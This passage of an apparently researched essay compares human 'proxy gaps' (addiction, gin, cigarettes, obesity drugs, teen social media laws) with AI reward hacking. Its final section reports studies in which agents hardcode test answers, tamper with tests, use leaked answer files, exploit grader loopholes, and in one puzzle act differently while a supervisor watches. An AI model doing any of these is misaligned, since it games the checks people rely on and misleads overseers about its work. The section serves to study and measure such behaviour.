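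The Vietnam study also gives reason to worry about technology. High prices, low purity, the need to inject and social disapproval kept heroin use down in the United States, and technology can weaken the first three. Hall and Weier point to Australia in the early 1990s, when cheap, pure heroin that people could smoke spread from disadvantaged groups into the middle class. The epidemic ended when the supply suddenly fell at the end of 2000, for reasons that researchers still dispute.

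### Wanting not to want

People can object to their own desires. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wishes he did not. The craving is a *first-order* desire, and the wish to be rid of it is a *second-order* desire because its object is another desire. Graham makes the same distinction between what people want and what they "want to want". An animal with only first-order desires might stop overeating when it felt full, but it would have no reason to change how tempted it will be tomorrow.

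*Self-binding* is a way of acting on a second-order desire. While a temptation is weak, a person limits what they will be able to do when it is strong. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast before he can hear it. Similarly, a shopper might take another street home to avoid the bakery.

Some methods remove the option, and others make it slower or more expensive. A person who blocks an app can usually unblock it, but the extra minute may be enough for the urge to pass. Drugs can change the experience. Naltrexone blocks the receptors that heroin acts on, so a dose of heroin gives little or no pleasure. A person on daily tablets has to decide every morning whether to take one, whereas an injection lasts about a month. Disulfiram doesn't reduce the pleasure of alcohol, but it blocks an enzyme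 that breaks down a toxic product of alcohol, so even one drink soon causes flushing and nausea. The effect is a quick punishment for drinking, like the one Garcia's rats learned from.

Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky, that people can choose surroundings with fewer temptations, depends on this ability. If people know their weaknesses, sellers can profit from helping them, and there is less need for anyone else to step in. Hanson therefore argued that those who call for more regulation tend to assume that people underestimate their self-control problems.

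Other commenters thought they do. One pointed out that supermarkets put candy beside the checkout, where customers have to wait. Another answered that, in theory, a rival store could attract those customers by hiding its candy. A third observed that nearly every treatment for addiction begins by getting people to admit they have underestimated the problem.

Experiments partly support both sides. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song report that giving American smartphone users a way to limit their own future screen time substantially reduced their use. People would set such limits only if they had a self-control problem and were at least somewhat aware of it, but the participants were only partly aware of theirs. Using an economic model, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that a lack of self-control accounts for about 31 percent of social media use.

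Stricter forms of self-binding attract fewer people. In an experiment in the Philippines, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 percent accepted; the rest did not want the account or did not trust themselves to succeed. The offer still raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at 12 months.

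Self-binding matters more if willpower is as limited as Yudkowsky believes. One of his commenters cited experiments in which a sugary drink seemed to restore depleted self-control. Those experiments rest on the theory that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next, but 23 laboratories that later tried to reproduce this in 2016, with more than 2,000 participants, found almost no effect. People do fail to resist temptation, but probably not because they have used up a store of mental energy.

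### Milk, alcohol and ancient DNA

Self-control and self-binding have to work separately in each person, but a genetic change could correct a mismatch for every later generation. Natural selection has already adapted some populations to new foods and drinks.

Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning. About two-thirds of humans do too. The rest keep making it as adults, which biologists call *lactase persistence*. Several mutations cause it, and they spread separately in Europe, parts of Africa and the Middle East among people with a history of keeping dairy animals.

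In Europe the main variant took a long time to spread. Richard Evershed, Mark Thomas and colleagues reported in 2022 that people used milk from early in the Neolithic, thousands of years before the variant was common, based on traces of milk fat in broken pots. They suggest that lactose does little harm to a well-fed adult but can cause dangerous diarrhea in someone starving or sick, so selection was strong mainly during famines and epidemics. In 2020, Joachim Burger and colleagues examined the DNA of men who died in a battle in northern Germany around 1200 BC. Few carried the variant, although most people in the region do now. Burger's team estimated that carriers had an advantage of about 6 percent per generation, among the strongest known for any human gene.

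Alcohol is closer to the usual argument, because people drink it for its effect on the brain. The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then breaks that down. Many East Asians carry a variant of the gene *ALDH2* that slows the second step. When they drink, acetaldehyde builds up, their faces flush and they feel sick, much as if they had taken disulfiram. People with two copies of the variant almost never drink heavily. Another variant, in the gene *ADH1B*, speeds up the first step and also protects against alcoholism. This variant seems to have spread in East Asia around the time of early rice farming. Some researchers think it spread because it discouraged people from drinking rice wine, but it may have spread because it protected against infection.

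Custom can overcome even this genetic limit. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues studied Japanese people in treatment for alcoholism and found that the share with one copy of the *ALDH2* variant rose from 2.5 percent in 1979 to 13 percent in 1992. A population's genes can't change that much in 13 years, so more of the people who felt ill when they drank were drinking anyway, presumably because of social pressure.

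Lactase persistence lets adults digest the lactose in milk, and the alcohol variants make drinking unpleasant, but none of them removes the desire that caused the trouble. Selection can close a proxy gap by making the new thing useful or by making it less attractive, and whichever helpful mutation is available may spread first.

Ancient DNA lets researchers look for such changes across the whole genome. In 2015, Iain Mathieson and colleagues compared 230 ancient people from Europe and western Asia with living Europeans and found clear signs of selection at 12 places in the genome, including the one that affects lactase persistence. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues searched 8,433 ancient genomes from the past 14,000 years, along with 6,510 modern ones, for variants that steadily became more or less common. They reported strong evidence of selection at 347 places, which suggests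 that humans have adapted to the farming era much more than researchers had thought.

Some of the genetic changes fit an adaptation to plentiful food. The combination of variants that predicts body fat in people today shifted toward leanness by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a tendency to store fat became less useful once farming made food more dependable, though early farmers also faced famines. Other changes were poorly suited to a farmer's diet. The main genetic risk factor for celiac disease, in which eating wheat damages the gut, rose from almost zero to about 20 percent in 4,000 years, possibly because it protected people against infection. We can't be sure that variants had the same effects in ancient people as in modern ones.

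### How long would it take?

Genes can't keep up with new products, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a population are a protective variant, and that each leaves 5 percent more descendants per generation than the alternative. The ratio of the variant to the alternative starts at 1 to 99 and grows by about 5 percent per generation. For the variant to reach 50 percent, the ratio has to grow 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 generations. At 28 years per generation, that is roughly 2,600 years. Going from 50 to 99 percent would take as long again.

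The time is about 1,300 years if the variant's advantage is 10 percent and about 13,000 years if it is 1 percent. It is longer if the variant starts as a single new mutation or if people need two copies to benefit.

In less than ten years, smartphones went from a novelty to something most American adults owned. In two generations, or 56 years, a gene variant with a 5 percent reproductive advantage would rise in frequency from 1 percent to only 1.1 percent. To reach 50 percent in that time, it would have to leave about ten times as many descendants per generation as its rival.

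Traits that many genes affect can start to shift sooner, because the variation already exists and the change doesn't depend on one rare gene. But the measured change is still slow: one standard deviation in 10,000 years, or about 0.003 standard deviations per generation. By comparison, obesity among American adults rose from about 30 to about 40 percent in just over 20 years.

Even 5 percent probably overstates the advantage of resisting most modern products. Selection acts only if the harm reduces the number of surviving descendants, and diabetes at 60 mostly comes too late for that. Drug overdoses kill many younger people, but at the American death rate of 2022, about 1 percent of the population would die of one over 30 years, some of them after having children. A variant that prevented every overdose would therefore have an advantage of around 1 percent from the lives it saved, though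 it might gain more by preventing addiction that keeps people from starting families. Variants that directly increase the number of children could spread faster, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce the desire for sugar or opioids.

The calculation also assumes that the same danger lasts long enough for selection to work. Cows have produced lactose for the roughly 9,000 years that people have milked animals, so one mutation could stay useful. A variant that reduced the pleasure of one synthetic opioid might do nothing against the drug that replaced it ten years later.

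## How do societies correct, and do they keep pace?

Humans take thousands of years to adapt genetically to a new product, but a parliament can tax it within months, and customs can change to discourage it within a lifetime. Graham calls such customs social antibodies. He compares the spread of cigarettes to that of an infection in a population never exposed to it before, and says customs against smoking took about 100 years to develop. He expects customs to protect people less and less unless they start to change as fast as new addictions appear.

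Cigarettes are only one case, and Graham described it from memory, without figures. Three others are gin in the 18th century, obesity and social media.

### Gin in eighteenth-century London

Poor Londoners mostly drank beer until the end of the 17th century. In 1689 England, then at war with France, banned French spirits. The next year Parliament encouraged people to distill their own from English grain, and anyone could set up a still. Taxes on beer rose while taxes on spirits fell. According to the historian Jessica Warner's figures in *The Intoxicating History of Gin* (History News Network), the average adult drank just over a third of a gallon of spirits in 1700, nearly twice that in 1720 and 1.3 gallons in 1729. Consumption peaked at 2.2 gallons in 1743.

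Those are national averages, and Londoners drank far more. The London Museum's *Drinking to destruction* cites a 1723 estimate that they each drank a pint a week, or 6.5 gallons a year.

Parliament passed eight Gin Acts between 1729 and 1751. The act of 1736 required gin sellers to buy a license that cost £50 a year, a price meant to be unaffordable. Only two sellers ever bought one. The rest sold gin illegally, and the illegal gin was more likely to poison people. Crowds attacked the informers who reported illegal sellers for a £5 reward, and Parliament effectively repealed the law in 1743.

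*Can legislation prevent debauchery?* (Warner, Her and colleagues, 2001) examined whether any of these laws worked by analyzing consumption from 1700 to 1771 together with wages, taxes and other influences. Each of the three major acts reduced drinking only briefly. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the state's limited means of enforcing the law locally.

Historians disagree most about the last act, passed in 1751. It allowed only people who paid rent and taxes to sell gin, and a third conviction for illegal selling could lead to transportation to the colonies. According to the University of Victoria, it also lowered license fees, so a respectable shopkeeper had less reason to break the law. History Hit's *What Was the Gin Craze?* reports that output fell from about 7 million gallons in 1751 to 4.25 million in 1752. History Today's *End of the Gin Craze* credits the act with succeeding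 where earlier laws had failed.

But grain became more expensive and wages fell in the same period. After bad harvests, Parliament banned distilling from grain between 1757 and 1760 to save the grain for bread. Warner and colleagues conclude that the act of 1751 "succeeded by accident rather than by design". It is plausible that the act caused much of the sudden drop in consumption in 1752 and that expensive grain then prevented the kind of recovery that had followed the earlier acts.

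Warner and colleagues also found that drinking declined only after large numbers of people had experienced the worst effects of spirits. If that experience helped end the craze, the correction could not have come much earlier, because people had to suffer the harm first.

The decline was far from complete. By one estimate at the end of the century, spirits still caused one in eight deaths among people over 20, and Victorian London had a panic over gas-lit "gin palaces". But the worst of the craze lasted about 30 years, from around 1720 to 1751.

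### Cigarettes

The cigarette machine that James Bonsack patented in the early 1880s made about 120,000 cigarettes a day, while a skilled worker could roll about 3,000. Cigarettes became much cheaper, but in the United States they did not become a mass habit until around the First World War, when armies issued them to soldiers. Americans smoked about 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963, the peak year.

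In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The US Surgeon General endorsed that conclusion 14 years later, and cigarette consumption per adult then began a long decline. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with less than 12 percent in 2022.

Laws and taxes helped reduce smoking. The United States banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, and many places later banned smoking in offices and restaurants. In rich countries, a 10 percent rise in price typically reduces consumption by about 4 percent, so taxes have an effect of their own. Graham argues that these laws could pass only because customs had already changed. That is plausible for restaurant bans, because they rely on other customers to object. But most of the change in customs came after research had established the danger,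 which took decades because lung cancer appears so long after a person starts smoking.

Tobacco use is falling worldwide. WHO (2025) estimates that 33.1 percent of people aged 15 and over used tobacco in 2000 and 19.5 percent in 2024. Among women the share fell from 16.5 to 6.6 percent, and among men from 49.8 to 32.5 percent. The steepest fall was in WHO's South-East Asia region, where 70 percent of men used tobacco in 2000 and 37 percent in 2024. Tobacco use is rising in 12 countries, though.

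WHO's statisticians fitted these trends to 2,034 national surveys, but only four surveys from 2024 were available, so the most recent figure depends heavily on earlier data. The number of tobacco users fell 13 percent, from 1.38 billion to 1.2 billion, according to EMPHNET's *WHO tobacco trends report*. The share of people using tobacco fell more because the world's population grew.

How long the correction took depends on when you start and stop counting. American consumption peaked about 80 years after Bonsack's machine, but only about 50 years after cigarettes became a mass habit. Graham's figure of 100 years runs from the arrival of cigarettes until most people thought smoking seedy, which happened well after consumption had started to fall.

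### Obesity and drugs that reduce appetite

People can't give up food the way smokers can give up cigarettes, so a correction for overeating has to reduce how much people eat or change what is in their food.

Britain tried the second approach with a tax. In 2016 the government announced a levy on soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, and it began collecting it in 2018. Many manufacturers reduced the sugar in their drinks during those two years. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that by early 2019 only about 15 percent of soft drinks exceeded the threshold, compared with an expected 49 percent without the levy. Manufacturers often replaced the sugar with sweeteners, which widened the gap between sweetness and energy but probably did most drinkers good.

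A newer group of drugs reduces appetite by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. GLP-1 makes a person feel full and slows the emptying of the stomach. The natural hormone lasts only minutes, but semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, lasts long enough for people to inject it once a week. Soft, energy-dense food may weaken the signal to stop eating, and these drugs strengthen it.

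In a trial that John Wilding and colleagues reported in 2021, 1,961 adults, nearly all with obesity, received advice on diet and exercise along with weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo. After 68 weeks, those on semaglutide had lost 14.9 percent of their body weight on average, compared with 2.4 percent for those on the placebo. In 2022, Ania Jastreboff and colleagues reported a larger effect for tirzepatide, which imitates two gut hormones, whereas semaglutide imitates one. People on the highest dose lost 20.9 percent in 72 weeks, compared with 3.1 percent on a placebo. But semaglutide had suppressed people's appetite without permanently changing it. When Wilding's team followed some participants for a year after the injections stopped, they had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

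Enough Americans now take these drugs to affect the national obesity rate. According to Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026), 11 percent of adults were taking one for weight loss in mid-2026, up from 3 percent in 2024. The share of adults with obesity fell from a peak of 39.9 percent in 2022 to 36.8 percent in 2026. These obesity rates are too low because people reported their own height and weight, but the trend is more reliable because Gallup has used the same method throughout.

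EMARKETER's *US adult obesity rates are finally declining in US* (2026) gives Gallup figures of 5.8 percent of adults taking the drugs in early 2024 and 12.4 percent in 2025. Gallup has since changed how it weights its samples, so these figures are not comparable with newer ones. Comparing the old 2025 figure with the new 2026 one could show a decline that never happened.

The drugs could account for the fall in obesity. A person with a body mass index of 35 who loses 15 percent of their weight ends up just below 30, the threshold for obesity. If 9 in every 100 adults had obesity when they began taking a drug, and a third of them have since dropped below 30, that alone would lower the national rate by 3 percentage points, about as much as it fell. The decline also roughly follows drug use across age groups, except among people over 65.

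The timing fits less well. According to DW, a study of more than 16 million adults suggested that obesity was already falling in 2023, when far fewer people took the drugs. So far only adults have seen a decline, and EMARKETER reports that obesity among young people has hit a new high.

American obesity began to rise quickly in the late 1970s and peaked about 45 years later. Worldwide, WHO's figures up to 2022 show no decline. If the American decline lasts, it will partly support Hanson's argument that sellers can profit from helping people resist temptation. The decline also complicates Graham's account, because the remedy in this case is a product of technology and didn't depend on customs changing.

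### Social media, age limits and the courts

Social media became a mass habit around 2010, as smartphones spread. Governments and courts have begun to act while researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers.

On December 10, 2025, Australia became the first country to require large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,100 children and families to study the law's effects. Three months after the law took effect, the share of under-16s with an account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, according to Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. But 81.5 percent still used such a platform, down only 4.4 percentage points. This figure includes children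 who watch YouTube without an account, which the law doesn't forbid. Still, children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before the ban, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026).

In a smaller study of 408 adolescents, 15 to 19 percent got around the rules with a fake account and 9 to 29 percent used someone else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). In the most common checks, users had to state their age or submit a photo.

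The ban did reduce the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media, from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. An individual child's decision to quit could not have done this. A limit that applies to all of a child's friends may be easier to accept than one that applies to that child alone.

Like the Gin Act of 1736, Australia's law goes further than its targets want and is hard to enforce. But three months is a short trial, and the government plans to double the maximum fine for platforms. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, which are useful even though some teenagers drink. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are preparing similar laws.

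In the United States, the pressure comes mainly from lawsuits. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The day before, a jury in New Mexico had also found against Meta, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The penalty in that case, for harm to children, eventually came to $942 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

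Meta settled with nearly all US states and territories in August. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, while other reports give about $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Part of the deal depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time (*Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms*, The Straits Times, 2026). This condition addresses Yudkowsky's worry that restrained companies lose customers to rivals with more tempting products.

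After Meta settled with the remaining plaintiff, Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was the only defendant in a second Los Angeles trial due to begin in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Thousands of lawsuits are still pending, and the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta over data privacy and hate speech rather than addiction.

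These cases have given companies a financial reason to change their products, but a verdict about one user's injuries is weak evidence of the average effect on teenagers, and it doesn't show that use has fallen. There is some evidence that adults were already losing interest. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* published survey data from the research firm GWI, in which adults in more than 50 countries spent almost 10 percent less time on social media in late 2024 than in 2022, although North America was an exception. This is only one company's survey, and there is no such drop among children in the Australian data.

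### How long did each correction take?

| Case | Mass uptake | Peak | Years from uptake to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gin, England | About 1720 | 1743 | About 30, to the lasting decline after 1751 |
| Cigarettes, United States | About 1915 | 1963 | About 50 |
| Obesity, United States | Late 1970s | About 2022 | About 45, if the decline lasts |
| Social media, teenagers | About 2010 | Not established | None after about 15 years |

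The delays show no clear trend over three centuries. Gin had the shortest delay, although England in 1720 had no medical statistics and hardly any police. One likely reason is that gin's harm was visible the same evening, while lung cancer takes decades to appear. The speed of a correction may depend more on how soon people can see the damage than on how modern the society is. If so, correcting social media's effects could take a long time, because any harm it does is gradual and hard to separate from other causes of unhappiness.

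The cases suggest that corrections usually lag inventions by decades, but also that a gap need not keep widening once it opens. High grain prices, cigarette taxes and appetite drugs seem to have reduced consumption, whereas strict limits with weak enforcement achieved little at first.

The four cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. People remember products that did great harm better than those that users abandoned. In 2010 Graham listed FarmVille, a farming game on Facebook with tens of millions of players, among the addictive replacements for older games. Its maker closed the original version at the end of 2020, and no law was needed. Counting such products would make corrections look faster. But the sample is also biased in the other direction, because gin and cigarettes are famous partly for having declined, while a product that has done moderate harm for centuries without causing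 alarm would be left out.

A decline can also mean people have moved to another product. After Australia's ban, the share of children using Pinterest, which the law didn't cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. WHO's tobacco figures leave out e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches. In UN News (2025), the WHO official Etienne Krug blames e-cigarettes for "a new wave of nicotine addiction" among the young.

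Switching to e-cigarettes can't explain most of the fall in tobacco use. If people used tobacco at the same rate as in 2000, there would be nearly 2 billion users today instead of 1.2 billion. WHO estimates that a little over 100 million people use e-cigarettes, many of whom still smoke or never smoked. Switching completely is also a partial correction for an adult smoker, since most of the harm from cigarettes comes from smoke rather than nicotine.

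### A model of the race

Graham's worry could be justified even if societies take no longer than before to correct for each addictive product. If such products arrive faster, people will live with more uncorrected ones at any one time.

A critic replied in 2019 that Graham had considered how technology improves, but not that making things more addictive probably gets harder too, because people found the easy ways to concentrate them, such as turning opium into heroin, long ago. The critic compared this to picking apples, where better ladders don't bring in ever more fruit if the remaining apples hang higher and higher.

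A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let G be the size of the proxy gap, added up over all products. Each year, new exploitation adds an amount a, and corrections remove a fraction c of the existing gap:

next year's G = G + a − cG

If a is constant, the gap stops changing when the correction, cG, equals a. It therefore settles at a/c, so even a slow correction keeps it from growing forever. For example, if a is 1 and societies correct 10 percent of the gap each year, the gap settles at 10.

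Now suppose a grows at rate g each year. After a while the gap tracks a/(c + g), so it grows at the same rate as a. The table starts from a gap of 10, with c at 10 percent and g at 5 percent.

| Years from now | New exploitation that year | Gap if c stays at 10% | Correction needed to hold the gap at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 16% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 18.1 | 27% |
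| 30 | 4.3 | 29.0 | 43% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 76.5 | More than 100% |

To hold the gap steady, corrections would also have to speed up by 5 percent a year. After about 47 years, society would have to remove the entire gap every year, and after that the gap would grow regardless. Corrections that only remove the existing gap eventually can't keep up with steady growth in exploitation, so a society would also have to lower *a*, for example by testing products before companies sell them.

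Graham thinks g is positive, but if the critic is right, it could be zero or negative. If a shrinks from year to year, the gap eventually shrinks too. Opioids fit the critic's view fairly well, since street drugs have largely been catching up with decades-old chemistry. Feeds fit it less well, because with software that tests millions of posts, each new attempt to hold attention takes very little effort. The critic's reasoning also applies to corrections, since warning labels and advertising bans are fairly easy to introduce and the problems that remain after them may be harder to correct.

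The model overstates how quickly societies respond, since it assumes that corrections begin in a product's first year. If they instead begin after 30 years, roughly the length of the gin craze, and then remove 10 percent a year, the gap settles at 40 instead of 10 when *a* stays at 1. The gap is larger because 30 years' worth of products are always waiting for a correction. Halving the delay would reduce the gap by 15, while doubling the speed of correction after the delay would reduce it by only 5.

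None of the four cases provides a value for g, or even for c. The share of people using tobacco fell by about 2.2 percent a year between 2000 and 2024, but that figure is the net result of some people quitting or dying and others starting. Estimating g would require a count of new addictive products over many decades, including the ones people soon gave up, and neither Graham nor his critic offers one.

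## Do more capable AI systems exploit their proxies more?

AI researchers can measure a proxy gap more directly than anyone can for a human drive. They score the same behavior twice, once with the reward used in training and once with a better measure withheld from the system. Experiments that compare weaker and stronger systems this way have had conflicting results on whether the gap widens with capability, partly because they measure different things. A system's *ability* to exploit a proxy is whether it can raise its score without doing the job. Its *tendency* is how often it does so when it could, and the *harm* is how much damage each case does. These can change in different directions as systems improve.

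### Two experiments from 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control in a patient, and an Atari game. They used reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. For each setting, they defined a true reward, which expressed what they wanted, and proxy rewards that differed from it. They then varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise in the agents' observations.

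More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The aim was to keep everyone's journey short, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition, and tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

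In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied *reward models*, which learn which answers people prefer and then supply the reward for training language models such as chatbots. Collecting enough human ratings to measure precisely the gap between a proxy's scores and people's preferences would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. They used most of its judgments on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

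The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. One way to optimize is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. For this method, a simple formula fits the gold score R:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit of optimizing, and β is how quickly over-optimization reduces that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000. The table uses made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

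| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In the earlier model of choosing the tastiest food, nourishment kept rising however long the list became. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score would also keep rising if the proxy differed from it only by independent, normally distributed noise. The fall in the gold score therefore requires something more, such as heavy-tailed errors or a proxy that fails outside the range of its training data.

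They also compared language models of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its proxy gap was almost the same, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, but their larger networks found a strategy that the smaller ones had not, whereas both of Gao's language models were optimized against the same flawed proxy under similar pressure. Two sizes are also weak evidence of a trend, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards.

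### Better programmers leave smaller gaps

Most recent studies test coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs on their own. Developers can't read all the code these agents produce, so they rely on automated tests, and the share of tests passed becomes the proxy. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a data-file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the same features, as a real user would. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

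All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did better on the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between the two scores, but no model's gap was zero. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. Gaps were larger on longer tasks, with a worst case of 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines.

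One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Instead, it stored the correct outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

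Such deliberate tricks were rare. A more typical case was a database program that handled each command correctly by itself but failed when a query combined several. It passed all the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones. This still counts as exploiting a proxy, which need not be deliberate, but an honest programmer of modest skill could have written the same program. The gap between visible and hidden test results shrinks in stronger models largely because they are better at building software, so it is weak evidence about what a strong model does when it finds a shortcut.

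Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) looked for the shortcuts directly with *EvilGenie*, a benchmark they first published in November 2025 and later updated with newer models. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the test cases and the testing script, which the agents could read and edit. They counted an agent as hacking if it wrote the expected answers into its program or tampered with the tests.

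Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in the hacking rate over time across ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The rate did fall among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, had hacked unusually often. GPT-5, one of the models tested, was also the only judge for most of this behavior. It agreed closely with human reviewers on clear cases, but there were only 12 confirmed cases to check it against.

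Agents seem more likely to cheat when honest work won't pass. Nine of the problems had flawed tests that rejected some correct answers, and agents hacked these far more often. In a separate comparison of the companies' own coding agents, OpenAI's Codex wrote the test answers into its solutions on 0.7 percent of the sound problems but on four of the nine flawed ones. Claude Code did so on 2.1 percent of the sound problems and three of the nine flawed ones.

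### Harder tasks bring hacking back

That pattern could make hacking appear to decline even if the tendency to hack hasn't changed. Suppose a model cheats on 20 percent of the problems it can't solve honestly. If it can solve 40 percent of a benchmark, it cheats on 12 percent of all the problems. A stronger successor with the same tendency solves 90 percent and cheats on only 2 percent. On a harder benchmark, of which it can solve 40 percent, it would cheat on 12 percent again. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, since their problems stayed the same while the models improved.

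Thaman (2026) tested this more directly in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. He gave 13 models office-like technical jobs with several steps, such as cleaning data or searching a large log for errors. Each job had an honest solution and some shortcuts, such as a stray file that contained the answers. He then made the honest work harder, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models took shortcuts more often in the harder versions. The table shows six of the models.

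| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is small enough to be due to chance, and Thaman bases his claim on the pattern across all the models. Solving a task without the shortcut typically took 12 steps on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, so the shortcut saved more work on the harder tasks.

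The table is also evidence against any simple link between capability and hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, so general skill at these tasks doesn't explain why o3 took shortcuts in about one case in eight and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

### What happens during training

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of capability because they differ in too many other ways. Researchers who train their own models can vary the size while keeping the same flawed reward, but they can afford this only with small models.

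Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open models on programming problems graded by a test program with three loopholes. One loophole let a model submit an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so it always matched the right answer. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and less than 10 percent on a complete set. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion.

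The 7-billion model had apparently not been trained to follow instructions beforehand, while the 14-billion model apparently had, so size may not explain all of the difference between their results. The contrast with the smallest model is much larger. In the 14-billion model, success on the complete tests rose to 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent as hacking took over, the same pattern Gao and colleagues had seen.

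Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, rewritten as text. In one, an agent is supposed to drive a boat around a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn them by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In another, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is watching, and the agent can see whether one is. Each puzzle has an observed score, which the agent is trained on, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

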